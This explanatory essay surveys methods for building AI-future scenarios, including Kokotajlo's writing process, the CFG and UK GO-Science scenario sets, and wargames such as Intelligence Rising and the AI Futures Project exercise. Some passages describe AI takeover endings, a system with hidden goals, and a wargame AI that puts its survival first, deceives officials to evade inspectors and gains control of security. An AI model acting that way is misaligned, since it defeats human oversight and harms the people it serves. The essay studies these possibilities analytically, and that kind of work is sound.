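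He could work quickly partly because he used other people's numbers. For the cost of training AI models, he relied mostly on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In his story, between 2020 and 2025, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model to a tenth, and the price of computing power also falls to a tenth. A model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 therefore costs 100 times less in 2025, or ten million dollars.

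But Kokotajlo also had to invent a great deal. He wrote that asking what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At several points he thought an event seemed implausible but kept it because he could not think of anything better and had to move on. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, since many older people rely on television, radio and newspapers. He added her objection to the text.

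Kokotajlo meant the scenario to continue past 2026. He had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI systems take over, but he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he published the earlier years without it. He later regretted how ending in 2026 affected readers. He thinks many people who believed transformative AI was more than 20 years away found the story reasonable without noticing that AI systems like the ones in his 2026 could soon speed up AI research.

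### What the authors learned by writing

Kokotajlo imagined that in 2026 hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots. Writing this down made him consider what they would talk about, and he realised that many would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions. A company might train its chatbot to give bland, approved answers, but users would find those boring and want more personality, which would put pressure on the company to loosen the rules. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "only thought to ask the question" once he had reached that part of the story.

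Kokotajlo had another such idea while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI. Companies in a close race have little reason to ask for rules that would slow everyone down. But if one of them pulls ahead and begins an intelligence explosion, its rivals can expect to lose, so regulation becomes attractive to them. He used the idea in AI 2027, where the trailing American companies call for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain, but by then the president is on OpenBrain's side. Someone who saw only the companies' public statements might conclude that they had become more worried about safety.

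The third example is the AI-built lie detector that made a treaty possible in one of the war games. The president's loyalty tests in the same game led to a coup and then a countercoup. The idea came more from the players than from writing, but someone still had to work out who would use the device next.

These examples show how a detailed story can raise questions that a probability alone would not. They don't show that writing was necessary, since another researcher could have thought of the same things in conversation. Kokotajlo is also reporting the ideas he remembers as useful, and nobody has counted the mistaken ones. He does say that writing can weaken the case for an idea, because a future that seemed plausible sometimes turns out to have plot holes its author can't fix.

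### Writing a scenario in three hours

Kokotajlo says people don't need to spend half a year writing a scenario. In exercises he has helped run, participants write for three hours and then spend an hour reading each other's work. At one event, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order of how fast AI progressed in each.

The shorter, 75-minute version of the template *[Your name]’s AGI scenario* gives writers 35 minutes to describe how someone creates the first AGI and 40 minutes to describe what happens afterwards. The template recommends allowing more time if possible. The same proportions would give about 85 and 95 minutes in a three-hour session.

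In the first part, writers answer prompts about when AGI will arrive, who will build it, how far behind other developers will be, how its builders will try to make it safe, and whether anyone will steal it. In the second part, they decide whether AGI speeds up AI research, whether it leads to superintelligence, how governments respond and how the story ends. The template's suggested definition of AGI is a system as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. Writers who use the same definition can compare their dates directly.

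The prompts list what to cover, but most of a writer's effort goes into working out how one event leads to the next. For example, a story might have reached the summer of 2027, with a company selling an AI agent that completes a well-specified, month-long software project about half the time.

The author next considers what customers would do. A shop that needs a payroll program could still hire a contractor, but if the agent is much cheaper, the shop could order the same program four times and keep the best version. If the failures were independent, at least one of the four would work 94 percent of the time. In practice, whatever makes the agent fail once will often make it fail again, so the real figure would be lower. The author decides that many customers would use the agent anyway.

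The shop then has four programs and doesn't know which of them works, so it needs someone to test them. The contractor who lost the original job has the right skills. The author writes that contractors begin to sell testing instead of programming.

These contractors now earn their living because customers distrust AI-written software. When a poorly tested program underpays thousands of people, the contractors ask for a law requiring a licensed professional to approve any AI-written program that handles wages. AI companies oppose it. The author started with a measure of what AI can do and has worked forward to a political conflict.

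A reader can dispute each step. If AI agents could test their own programs reliably by the summer of 2027, customers wouldn't need the contractors, and there would be no campaign for licences. The author would have to rewrite the story from the second step onward.

### Finding where two scenarios diverge

Two people who have each written a scenario can compare them date by date to find the first important difference. In Kokotajlo's example, the two stories are basically the same for three years, then one has an intelligence explosion while in the other AI gradually transforms the economy. The writers then know what they disagree about and roughly when they will find out who was right. This works even if each scenario is only a page long.

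*Scenario Forecasting Workshop Materials and Learnings* (2024), which Lifland helped write, describes a more structured comparison. Participants wrote scenarios in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and exchanged them in groups of three. They then asked how their median date for superintelligence would change if another person's scenario came true up to a given stage.

Say a reader's median date for superintelligence is 2040. Seeing the first two stages happen would only move it to 2039, but seeing the third would move it to 2031. The third stage is then probably the main source of disagreement, because the reader doesn't expect it and thinks it would matter a lot. If the median stayed near 2040 even after the fourth stage, the reader would doubt that those events lead to superintelligence soon.

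Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. A student group that later ran its own version replaced the questions about probabilities with forecasts of scores on seven AI benchmarks. The group thought the exercise was better without the probability questions, and that about three benchmarks would have been enough. The feedback comes from people who chose to attend, so it is better evidence of whether they enjoyed the exercise than of whether their forecasts improved.

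### The contest and its weak entries

AI Futures Project wanted other people to write competing scenarios and offered $2,500 for a high-quality one. The contest drew about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo described as very low quality. In one, life continued as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved peacefully to global government. Kokotajlo thought both might be possible but marked them down for plausibility. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

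The judges applied their own view of what is plausible, and some readers would say that AI 2027 has the same fault as the first entry. Its story goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year, and Collier found some of the later events implausible. But AI 2027 includes the steps in between, unlike an entry that jumps straight from ordinary life to a takeover. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress about 4-fold in March and about 50-fold in September, so a sceptic can say which increase seems too large.

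Kokotajlo gives Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* as an example of good work. It goes period by period and covers politics, ordinary life, the technology and alignment. He most wants to see people who expect AI to go well write scenarios at least a tenth as detailed as AI 2027. He thinks optimists tend to leave out the hardest part. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes what AI could do for the world, but Kokotajlo objects that it has no dates and assumes somebody has already solved alignment.

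He suggests that people with less time accept AI 2027 up to the point where they disagree and write their own continuation from there. That saves a lot of research, but the new author also accepts all the earlier events in the story. Someone who starts from the story's October 2027 has already accepted that AI does research better than any human, and an optimist may disagree well before then.

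## How do foresight teams build a set of several scenarios?

An author who writes a single timeline chooses one event at each step and drops the alternatives. Foresight teams want to keep some of those alternatives, but the answers to even nine open questions can combine in hundreds of ways, and nobody will read hundreds of stories. Most foresight methods help teams choose a few combinations worth writing about.

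### Two axes and four stories

In the simplest method, a team lists the factors that could shape the future, picks the two it considers most important and uncertain, and crosses them. CFG's *The future of AI*, which presents the think tank's scenarios to readers, uses two such axes. AI progress is either fast or gradual, and either one dominant developer or many competing ones control advanced AI. A team that stopped there might write these four stories:

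| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | One company automates AI research and reaches superintelligence alone | Several companies and countries automate AI research within months of each other |
| **Gradual progress** | One company sells most of the AI that businesses use | Hundreds of suppliers sell cheap, specialised AI |

People can remember four stories, and neighbouring stories are easy to compare because they differ in only one respect. But the method leaves out whatever isn't on an axis. In the top left story, the company's superintelligence might or might not obey the company. Those are very different futures, and the author has to pick one even though the table doesn't include that choice. The choice of axes matters just as much. Shell's early scenarios for France crossed two uncertainties that managers already knew about, and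 the managers learned nothing new from them.

### Asking experts in rounds

The Delphi method collects expert judgements without letting the most senior or talkative person decide. Experts answer the same questions separately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing much.

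Suppose a team asks seven experts when AI agents will first make AI research three times as fast. They answer 2027, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2050, so the median is 2030. The expert who said 2050 expects a long shortage of chips, which some of the others had not considered. In the second round, the answers are 2028, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2045. The median has moved one year, to 2031, and the range has shrunk from 23 years to 17. The team now has a date for a slow scenario and a possible reason for it, the chip shortage.

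A narrower range can mean that the experts learned from each other's arguments, or only that they felt uncomfortable giving estimates far from the group's. The numbers look the same either way, so the written reasons are often more useful than the final median. More rounds also won't correct a blind spot that all seven experts share.

### Scoring how events affect each other

Cross-impact analysis is useful when the uncertainties influence each other. The team scores how much more or less likely each event would make every other event, then looks for combinations in which the events support each other. In the invented example below, a positive score means the event on the left makes the event at the top more likely. If the event on the left doesn't happen, the sign of the score is reversed.

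| | AI research is automated | The US and China race | Companies publish their best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research is automated** | – | +3 | −2 |
| **The US and China race** | +2 | – | −2 |
| **Companies publish their best models** | +1 | −1 | – |

One possible future has automated research and a race, and companies keep their best models to themselves. Automated research gets +2 from the race and −1 from the lack of published models, so its total is +1 and it fits. The race gets +3 and +1, so it fits too. Publication gets −4, which fits a future without it. Since all three fit, the combination is consistent.

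If the companies published their models in that future, publication would still score −4, so the combination would be inconsistent. Only one other of the eight combinations is consistent, the one with no automated research, no race and open publication.

Cross-impact analysis is good at exposing combinations that sound reasonable but would not last. However, its results depend heavily on the scores. If the team decides that published models help research much more and raises that score from +1 to +3, none of the eight combinations is consistent any more. A reader who sees only the final scenarios would not know how close the team came to a different answer. The method also describes the world at only one point in time, so someone still has to work out how the world gets there.

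### Working backwards from a goal

Backcasting starts with a future that the team wants. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), recommends it to policymakers as one way to use its set of scenarios. Policymakers describe the future they want in 2030 and work back to today to find the actions it requires. They then separate what the UK controls from what it can only influence, and look for actions that would help in several futures.

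For example, the goal might be a binding international limit on large training runs by 2030. Governments won't sign unless they can detect cheating, so somebody has to test inspection methods by about 2028. In 2027, that requires access to data centres and money for research. The UK can pay for the research and offer to host the talks, but it can't make the United States or China sign.

Backcasting is useful for finding work that has to start early. It produces a normative scenario, which can look more achievable than it is because the team assumed success at the start. In this example, the two largest countries could still refuse even if every step went to plan.

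### How CFG got from 25 parameters to 210 combinations

Morphological analysis can handle many more variables than two axes can. A team gives each variable a few possible values, lists every combination and removes those that are contradictory or not worth writing a story about. CFG used this method for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a scenario set published in July 2025.

CFG reports starting with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, though its tables list only 22. It wanted the final variables to be as independent of each other as possible. It therefore dropped parameters that mostly matter through their effect on others, such as a global recession, and parameters that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. Nine remained, each of which is either true or false in 2030 or whenever the story ends:

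- AI agents can reliably do common work tasks of more than five steps.
- AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse of AI.
- Developers have an alignment method that works even when people can no longer judge an AI system's output.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
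- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP (an open-weight model).
- The United States and China have both started huge projects to beat each other in AI.
- A binding international agreement limits AI development.

Nine yes/no variables give 2^9, or 512, combinations. CFG published four rules for removing some of them. One removes futures with neither automated AI research nor an alignment method, because misalignment matters less when AI is weaker. Another removes futures with a US–China race but no automated AI research. A third removes futures with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead but no international agreement. The last rule, as printed, removes futures that combine powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails.

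The rules affect three separate groups of variables, so it is easy to count what they leave:

| Variables | Combinations before the rules | Combinations after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment, US–China race | 8 | 5 |
| Front-runner, narrow American lead, agreement | 8 | 7 |
| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 3 |
| Useful agents | 2 | 2 |
| **All nine (multiplied)** | **512** | **210** |

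In the first row, research is automated and the other two variables can each take either value, which gives four combinations. Without automated research, the rules allow only one combination, in which alignment is solved and there is no race.

Two of the rules don't match their explanations. CFG says it left out futures with open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, because misuse is more relevant to policy. The printed rule instead removes the futures in which guardrails fail. One of the published endings is about hackers misusing an open-weight model, so CFG evidently followed its explanation. Either version removes one combination in four, so the total is still 210. The other mismatch is in the definition of the American lead, which is less than a year in the list of variables but at least a year in the explanation of the rule. The rule only makes sense with the first definition,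 since an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China.

The rules also allow some strange futures. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can speed up all AI research threefold but can't reliably do five-step tasks that are common in ordinary jobs. Removing those would leave 126. Others include both a US–China race and a binding agreement. That is possible if the race comes first, but yes/no variables don't record the order of events. They also don't record degree, so an American lead of one week counts the same as one of eleven months.

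CFG's staff relied mostly on judgement to reduce the remaining combinations, grouping them into about ten narratives by discussing which differences would matter to a policymaker. For instance, they described a typical path to US–China conflict as one with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, which fits 24 of the 210 combinations. They didn't write a separate story for a change in another variable, such as the availability of open-weight models, if it didn't alter the decisions policymakers faced. CFG says it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind, but also that it wanted no more than ten.

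Listing the combinations was still worthwhile, because it makes a team consider some it would not have thought of, and outsiders can challenge each published rule. They can't challenge the grouping in the same way, because CFG did not publish which of the 210 combinations went into which narrative.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

After comments from experts and several rewrites, the ten narratives became five scenarios, each with two endings.

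In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, and by early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, is betting on one last enormous training run. In one ending, A Bright Winter, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people gradually find good uses for the systems they already have. In another, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds and a rival soon releases an open-weight model that is almost as good. A group of researchers breaks the rival's protections against misuse in December 2027, and criminals use the altered model to automate hacking. Governments ban the publication of large models, but they cannot recall the one already online.

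In the Big AI scenario, agents are more capable but still need human oversight. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves towards restricting open models, and a few companies take over the market. CFG uses one ending to ask what happens to workers when digital labour drives growth, and the other to ask what governments can do about companies they can no longer challenge.

Progress is faster in the other three. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident around the end of 2027 slows development. In its Licensed Utopia ending, progress continues under tight control. Arms Race ends either in a war that includes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or in a long rivalry. Take-off leads to superintelligence. In its Loss of Control ending, by 2031 AI systems are trying to consolidate their power. CFG revised Take-off's other ending to include more developers around the world after Chinese companies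 such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

Besides training compute, CFG estimated how well AI would do in each scenario on the RE-Bench research tasks. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, where 1 is the level of a strong reference solution. CFG assumed gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones. For the Take-off scenario, it used the median forecast from the forecasting website Metaculus, which was 1.21 by the end of 2025. CFG calls these numbers illustrations, not predictions, but readers can use them to tell early on which scenario the world is closest to.

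CFG says it consulted 20 experts, and it names 18 of them. They came from universities, civil society and government, and CFG excluded people who worked for AI companies. It sent the experts a first draft in September 2024 and held feedback sessions in November. Their feedback led to some substantial changes, including the second ending of Arms Race. CFG rightly says it used only "elements" of the Delphi method, because the experts joined open discussions instead of submitting anonymous answers in rounds. They also saw the scenarios only after CFG had chosen the main narratives, and it is easier to correct a draft than to notice that a scenario is missing.

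Three of the 18 named experts were CFG senior fellows. Two others, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were writing AI 2027 at the time. CFG also used AI 2027's estimates of available computing power. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

### The British government's scenarios

GO-Science built its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Unlike CFG, GO-Science let outside experts make the final selection, and they voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

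For the June 2026 update, GO-Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty and replaced the two extremes for each uncertainty with scores from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The team rewrote the earlier scenarios with new evidence rather than filtering all of these combinations. It also added one scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
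|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A 5 for security means that AI systems mostly act as intended and misuse is limited, while a 5 for job displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems.

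In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and most organisations give AI little autonomy, so the economy changes less than people expected. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but cheap open-weight models spread widely. They bring growth, frequent cyberattacks and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same capability score. By 2030, or a year earlier in Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, companies keep people involved in most tasks, use AI to produce more, and create enough new jobs to keep unemployment stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace workers with AI, and only half of those workers find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

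CFG dropped job losses as a separate variable because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. GO-Science treated them as separate to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. Its two middle scenarios are a good argument for treating job losses separately, because a labour ministry would need quite different plans for each scenario.

Take-Off combines an arms race with AI that beats experts at nearly every cognitive task. The leading system has hidden goals, and people have already given it control of critical infrastructure.

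The table also shows gaps in the set. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 scores 1 for both security and cooperation, so a policymaker can't use the set to explore how extremely capable AI might go well. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three scenarios where AI is at least moderately capable, although GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or high costs could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable.

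The report's main findings are that AI will keep improving, could bring large economic and scientific benefits, and could cause serious and perhaps existential harm unless governments intervene. It also expects significant effects on office work, uneven adoption, continued global competition and a frontier market dominated by a few companies. Some of these findings follow from how GO-Science set up the scales. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than today's, so AI improves in all five futures. The evidence that AI will keep improving therefore has to come from the research behind the scenarios, not from their agreement.

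### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that could lead there. They might not do that with a story marked "5 percent". GO-Science also left likelihoods out, arguing that calculating probabilities doesn't resolve deep uncertainty, where people don't know the range of possible outcomes.

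Officials with a fixed budget will find this frustrating. Suppose they can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Retraining would save the country £2 billion in Transformation Economy and nothing in the other scenarios. Better monitoring of AI in critical infrastructure would save £20 billion in Take-Off and nothing in the others. These numbers are invented, but any such choice depends on how likely each scenario is. If Transformation Economy has a 30 percent chance and Take-Off has 5 percent, monitoring is worth £1 billion on average and retraining £600 million. If Take-Off has only a 2 percent chance, monitoring is worth £400 million and retraining is the better choice.

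The officials don't need exact probabilities, though. Monitoring is the better choice whenever Take-Off is more than a tenth as likely as Transformation Economy. They only have to judge whether it is, which is much easier than agreeing on a figure such as 5 percent or 2 percent. Some policies would be worth their cost in every scenario, and for those the probabilities hardly matter.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) side mostly with the scenario builders. They argue that governments should plan for AGI even if they think it unlikely, as they should for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. In their view, planners should concentrate on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments are not adequately prepared for. But calling a scenario "plausible"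 is itself a rough judgement of its probability, and far more dangers meet that description than any government can prepare for.

Sarma and colleagues make a better argument when they call for forecasts that depend on decisions, such as how a timeline would change with more investment or a diplomatic agreement. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help officials judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. A scenario can describe the decision, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of the event with and without it.

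A percentage for a whole scenario would mean little, since any detailed story has a probability close to zero. GO-Science's five scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, because the real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. Putting probabilities on single variables would make more sense. For example, CFG could ask forecasters how likely AI agents are to make AI research three times as fast by 2030, and GO-Science could ask how likely a capability score of 5 is.

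Teams that refuse to give probabilities still make judgements about likelihood. CFG removed combinations it found implausible. GO-Science expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios, at least in that respect. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it took high AI capability as given and used only the three with a score of at least 3. These choices may be reasonable, but stated probabilities would be easier to challenge.

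### What software can do

Building a set of scenarios by hand takes a long time. CFG took about eight months. Language models can do part of the writing. Three of them wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' report, while the researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text. Other researchers have used language models to draft scenarios in foresight workshops.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, argue that scenarios drafted by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves or include invented facts. The studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Their own program, Polyscene, creates scenarios by searching through sequences of events according to written rules, without using a language model.

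To use Polyscene, an analyst first lists the possible events, what each one requires and what it changes. In a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, for example, a cartel can maintain an embargo only while its members cooperate. The analyst also lists what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about and what it currently expects. Polyscene then searches for sequences of events up to a chosen length. It rejects those in which events contradict each other, actors do things for no reason, nothing important to the organisation changes, or the future matches the organisation's expectations. It returns one story for each different ending.

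The Shell example allows 14 sequences of at most three events, including one with no events. Twelve fail a test, leaving one in which a war leads to an embargo and one in which a cartel splits while the economy grows.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran the program on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They gave it the situation on 1 January 2021, mostly from news data, and allowed up to five events. The program took about eight seconds to produce eight scenarios, which put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three of those pairs exchanged strikes or went to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two did not, and neither did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

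Someone picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But random picking is an easy standard to beat, since anyone following the news in 2020 would have worried about the same three conflicts. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars had happened. They used older data to set the program's thresholds, and they don't present the result as an independent test.

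The stories are less convincing than the list of wars. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, although the program's starting data lists the two countries as hostile. In the simplest story about Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. A policymaker who prepared for these sequences would have watched for the wrong warning signs.

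Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied their program to shipping disruptions, and three of the 11 outcomes they counted came true. Its scenarios included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage required more than five events under the rules. The program also could not predict that a shipping company would move cargo across Panama by rail, because the model had no railway.

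Nobody has yet reported using Polyscene on the future of AI, and it would be harder than using it on wars or shipping. For wars, the researchers could start from an established list of 20 kinds of international event. For shipping, they had to assemble the list themselves from several sources. For AI, they would also have to decide what a superintelligence could do and what goals it would have. If an analyst left out the possibility of an AI system deceiving its developers, none of the resulting scenarios would include it.

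## What do role-playing exercises add?

Someone who writes a scenario alone controls both sides of every negotiation. If the plot needs China's leaders to believe an American promise, the author can have them believe it. In a role-playing exercise, someone else plays China, and the American player has to persuade them. The players also keep secrets from each other, whereas an author knows every secret in the story.

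An event in a game usually happens because at least one player wanted it and nobody else managed to stop it, so the story is less likely to depend on someone acting against their own interests. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that games are most useful when the outcome depends on how several actors' decisions interact and nobody has a full list of the options. It cites research on predicting decisions in conflicts, in which both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined being in the other side's position. Groups that played the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the actual decisions.

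Researchers could compare the predictions with how those conflicts turned out. They can't yet do this for games about transformative AI, so the research shows that role-play can help with prediction, but not whether it does for AI.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the first study to report results from role-playing AI futures. It covers a game called Intelligence Rising, which it dates to 2018, though Avin and two Oxford researchers had tried a first version in July 2017. At first the game had almost no rules, so players said what they wanted to do and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers added more structure at workshops in 2019 and 2020, then moved the game online during the pandemic.

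Four teams play the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. The designers tried other teams, but those with no AI research and no direct power over it had little to do. Each turn represents about two years. According to the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a turn takes about half an hour and a game has four to six turns.

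Each turn, a team makes up two actions to take and assigns its AI researchers to projects. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep one of the two actions secret. China's team might publicly fund chip factories while secretly trying to hack Alphabet.

Research follows a technology tree, in which players have to develop simpler technologies before more advanced ones. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and reward. The fourth and last level is transformative AI. Technologies along the way bring benefits, such as automated propaganda that increases a team's influence, but also problems that governments have to deal with.

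The facilitator rolls several dice to decide whether an action works, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If a hack needed at least one success and the facilitator rolled three dice, it would work about 70 percent of the time.

A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by getting well ahead of everyone else in military power, cyber power, influence or money and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or somebody develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

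### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. The three facilitators each listed what they had seen repeatedly, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them sort these observations into 12 groups.

In the exercises, teams playing companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety was important, but put most of their own researchers on making AI more capable and hurried to catch up on safety near the end. Companies usually sided with their own governments. The Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned as one, though nobody had told them to. American companies usually wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation.

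Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side about to lose the race attacked the leader, for example with a cyberattack to stop or steal its research. Few games produced a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly, and when one did, somebody usually cheated. Around a third of the more recent games included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over its chip factories. Losing those factories slowed AI but didn't stop it.

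No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew about the dangers. Players did sometimes agree to pause earlier, and those games often went better.

The game's rules could explain this just as well as the pressure of a race could. Suppose a team thinks its AI has a 40 percent chance of being safe. If the team deploys the AI on the final turn, it has a 40 percent chance of winning. If the team waits, the game ends and it probably doesn't win. A real company could spend another year on testing and still be in business.

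Some of the other patterns follow partly from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments keep falling behind the technology, but they say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also found that China could nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States could. When an American team tried, the facilitators made it pass extra tests that represented opposition in Congress or the courts. That difference may be realistic, but it came partly from what the facilitators already believed before the game started.

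### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The exercise that helped shape AI 2027 covers a much shorter period in more detail. In its scenario, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. AI Futures Project has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists.

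The biggest difference from Intelligence Rising is that somebody plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took that role in a game with about a dozen people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he describes sitting across from the president and chief of staff, next to a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. He rolled dice to find out what his AI valued. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

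Each round takes 30 minutes and covers a few months. The AI becomes more capable at the pace described in AI 2027, whatever the players believe about it. Players can therefore learn what might follow from a superhuman coder, but not whether one will arrive in 2027.

A round might go like this. The events are invented, but the AI has the goal that Adler rolled.

The facilitator announces that AI has made the American company's research several times faster, and that China is close behind. The player representing AI safety asks the company for two months of testing. The chief executive refuses because China wouldn't wait. The safety player then goes to the president, who isn't very interested in testing but sends inspectors out of worry that the company is becoming too powerful.

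The inspectors could discover what the AI really values, so the AI player wants an ally in the White House. The AI privately tells the chief of staff that the company hid a security breach. China's player sees the Americans arguing and launches a cyberattack on the company's data centre.

The facilitator now has to decide which actions succeed. In this round, the attack destroys a week's work, and the president, who has just learned about the earlier breach, loses all trust in the chief executive. The president puts the AI in charge of the company's security.

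In this exercise, the reasons for a president to give a misaligned AI that much power came from players pursuing their own goals, whereas an author would have had to invent them. But if the facilitator had ruled that the inspectors noticed the AI's private message, the next round would have been about a dangerous AI instead of a dishonest chief executive.

Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would think of. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but then the outcome depends even more on how powerful the facilitator thinks AI will be.

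Most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions only some of the time. Every game includes cyberattacks, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have ended in a third world war.

### Are repeated outcomes evidence?

A game shows what its players think other people would do. In *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, Eli Lifland writes that his team's exercises lack experts to play the Chinese government, and sometimes lack experts for technical roles or the American government. Players forget about important options or don't know which actions would be reasonable.

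The Intelligence Rising facilitators noticed the same problem. Their players came mostly from Europe and the United States and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans who had been playing a Democratic president found it hard to switch to a Republican. Two of the reported patterns are that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce the danger, and that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tends to end badly. Both patterns could just as easily reflect the players' views of China and the Republican Party.

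The players also had a lot in common. Groups found the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games were at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is widespread. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic. It probably did, but people who have read the same books and blog posts will also tend to expect the same race.

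Forty-three similar games therefore provide less evidence about how often a pattern occurs than 43 independent ones. To estimate the equivalent number of independent games, statisticians divide the number of games, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between the results of any two games. Nobody has measured r for Intelligence Rising, but the 43 games would be equivalent to about three independent games if r were 0.3 and about eight if it were 0.1.

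The records are also thin. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the games, and the study mostly describes frequencies with words like "often" and "quite a few". Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) have since published a peer-reviewed version in *Futures*, but it covers the same games, so it adds no independent evidence.

Newer games have tried other players and starting points. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played *AGI × Animals Wargame* to test their strategies against fast AI progress. Conflicts between great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. But the organisers had set out to test those strategies under geopolitical stress, so it isn't surprising that geopolitics dominated.

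Three of the about 40 players in The Endgame represented the public. They had nothing to do for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* treats this as a design failure, but the episode also shows that a game with only governments and companies leaves out how the public might act. A player of both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise complained that in each, the game master had to decide quickly whether creative strategies would work.

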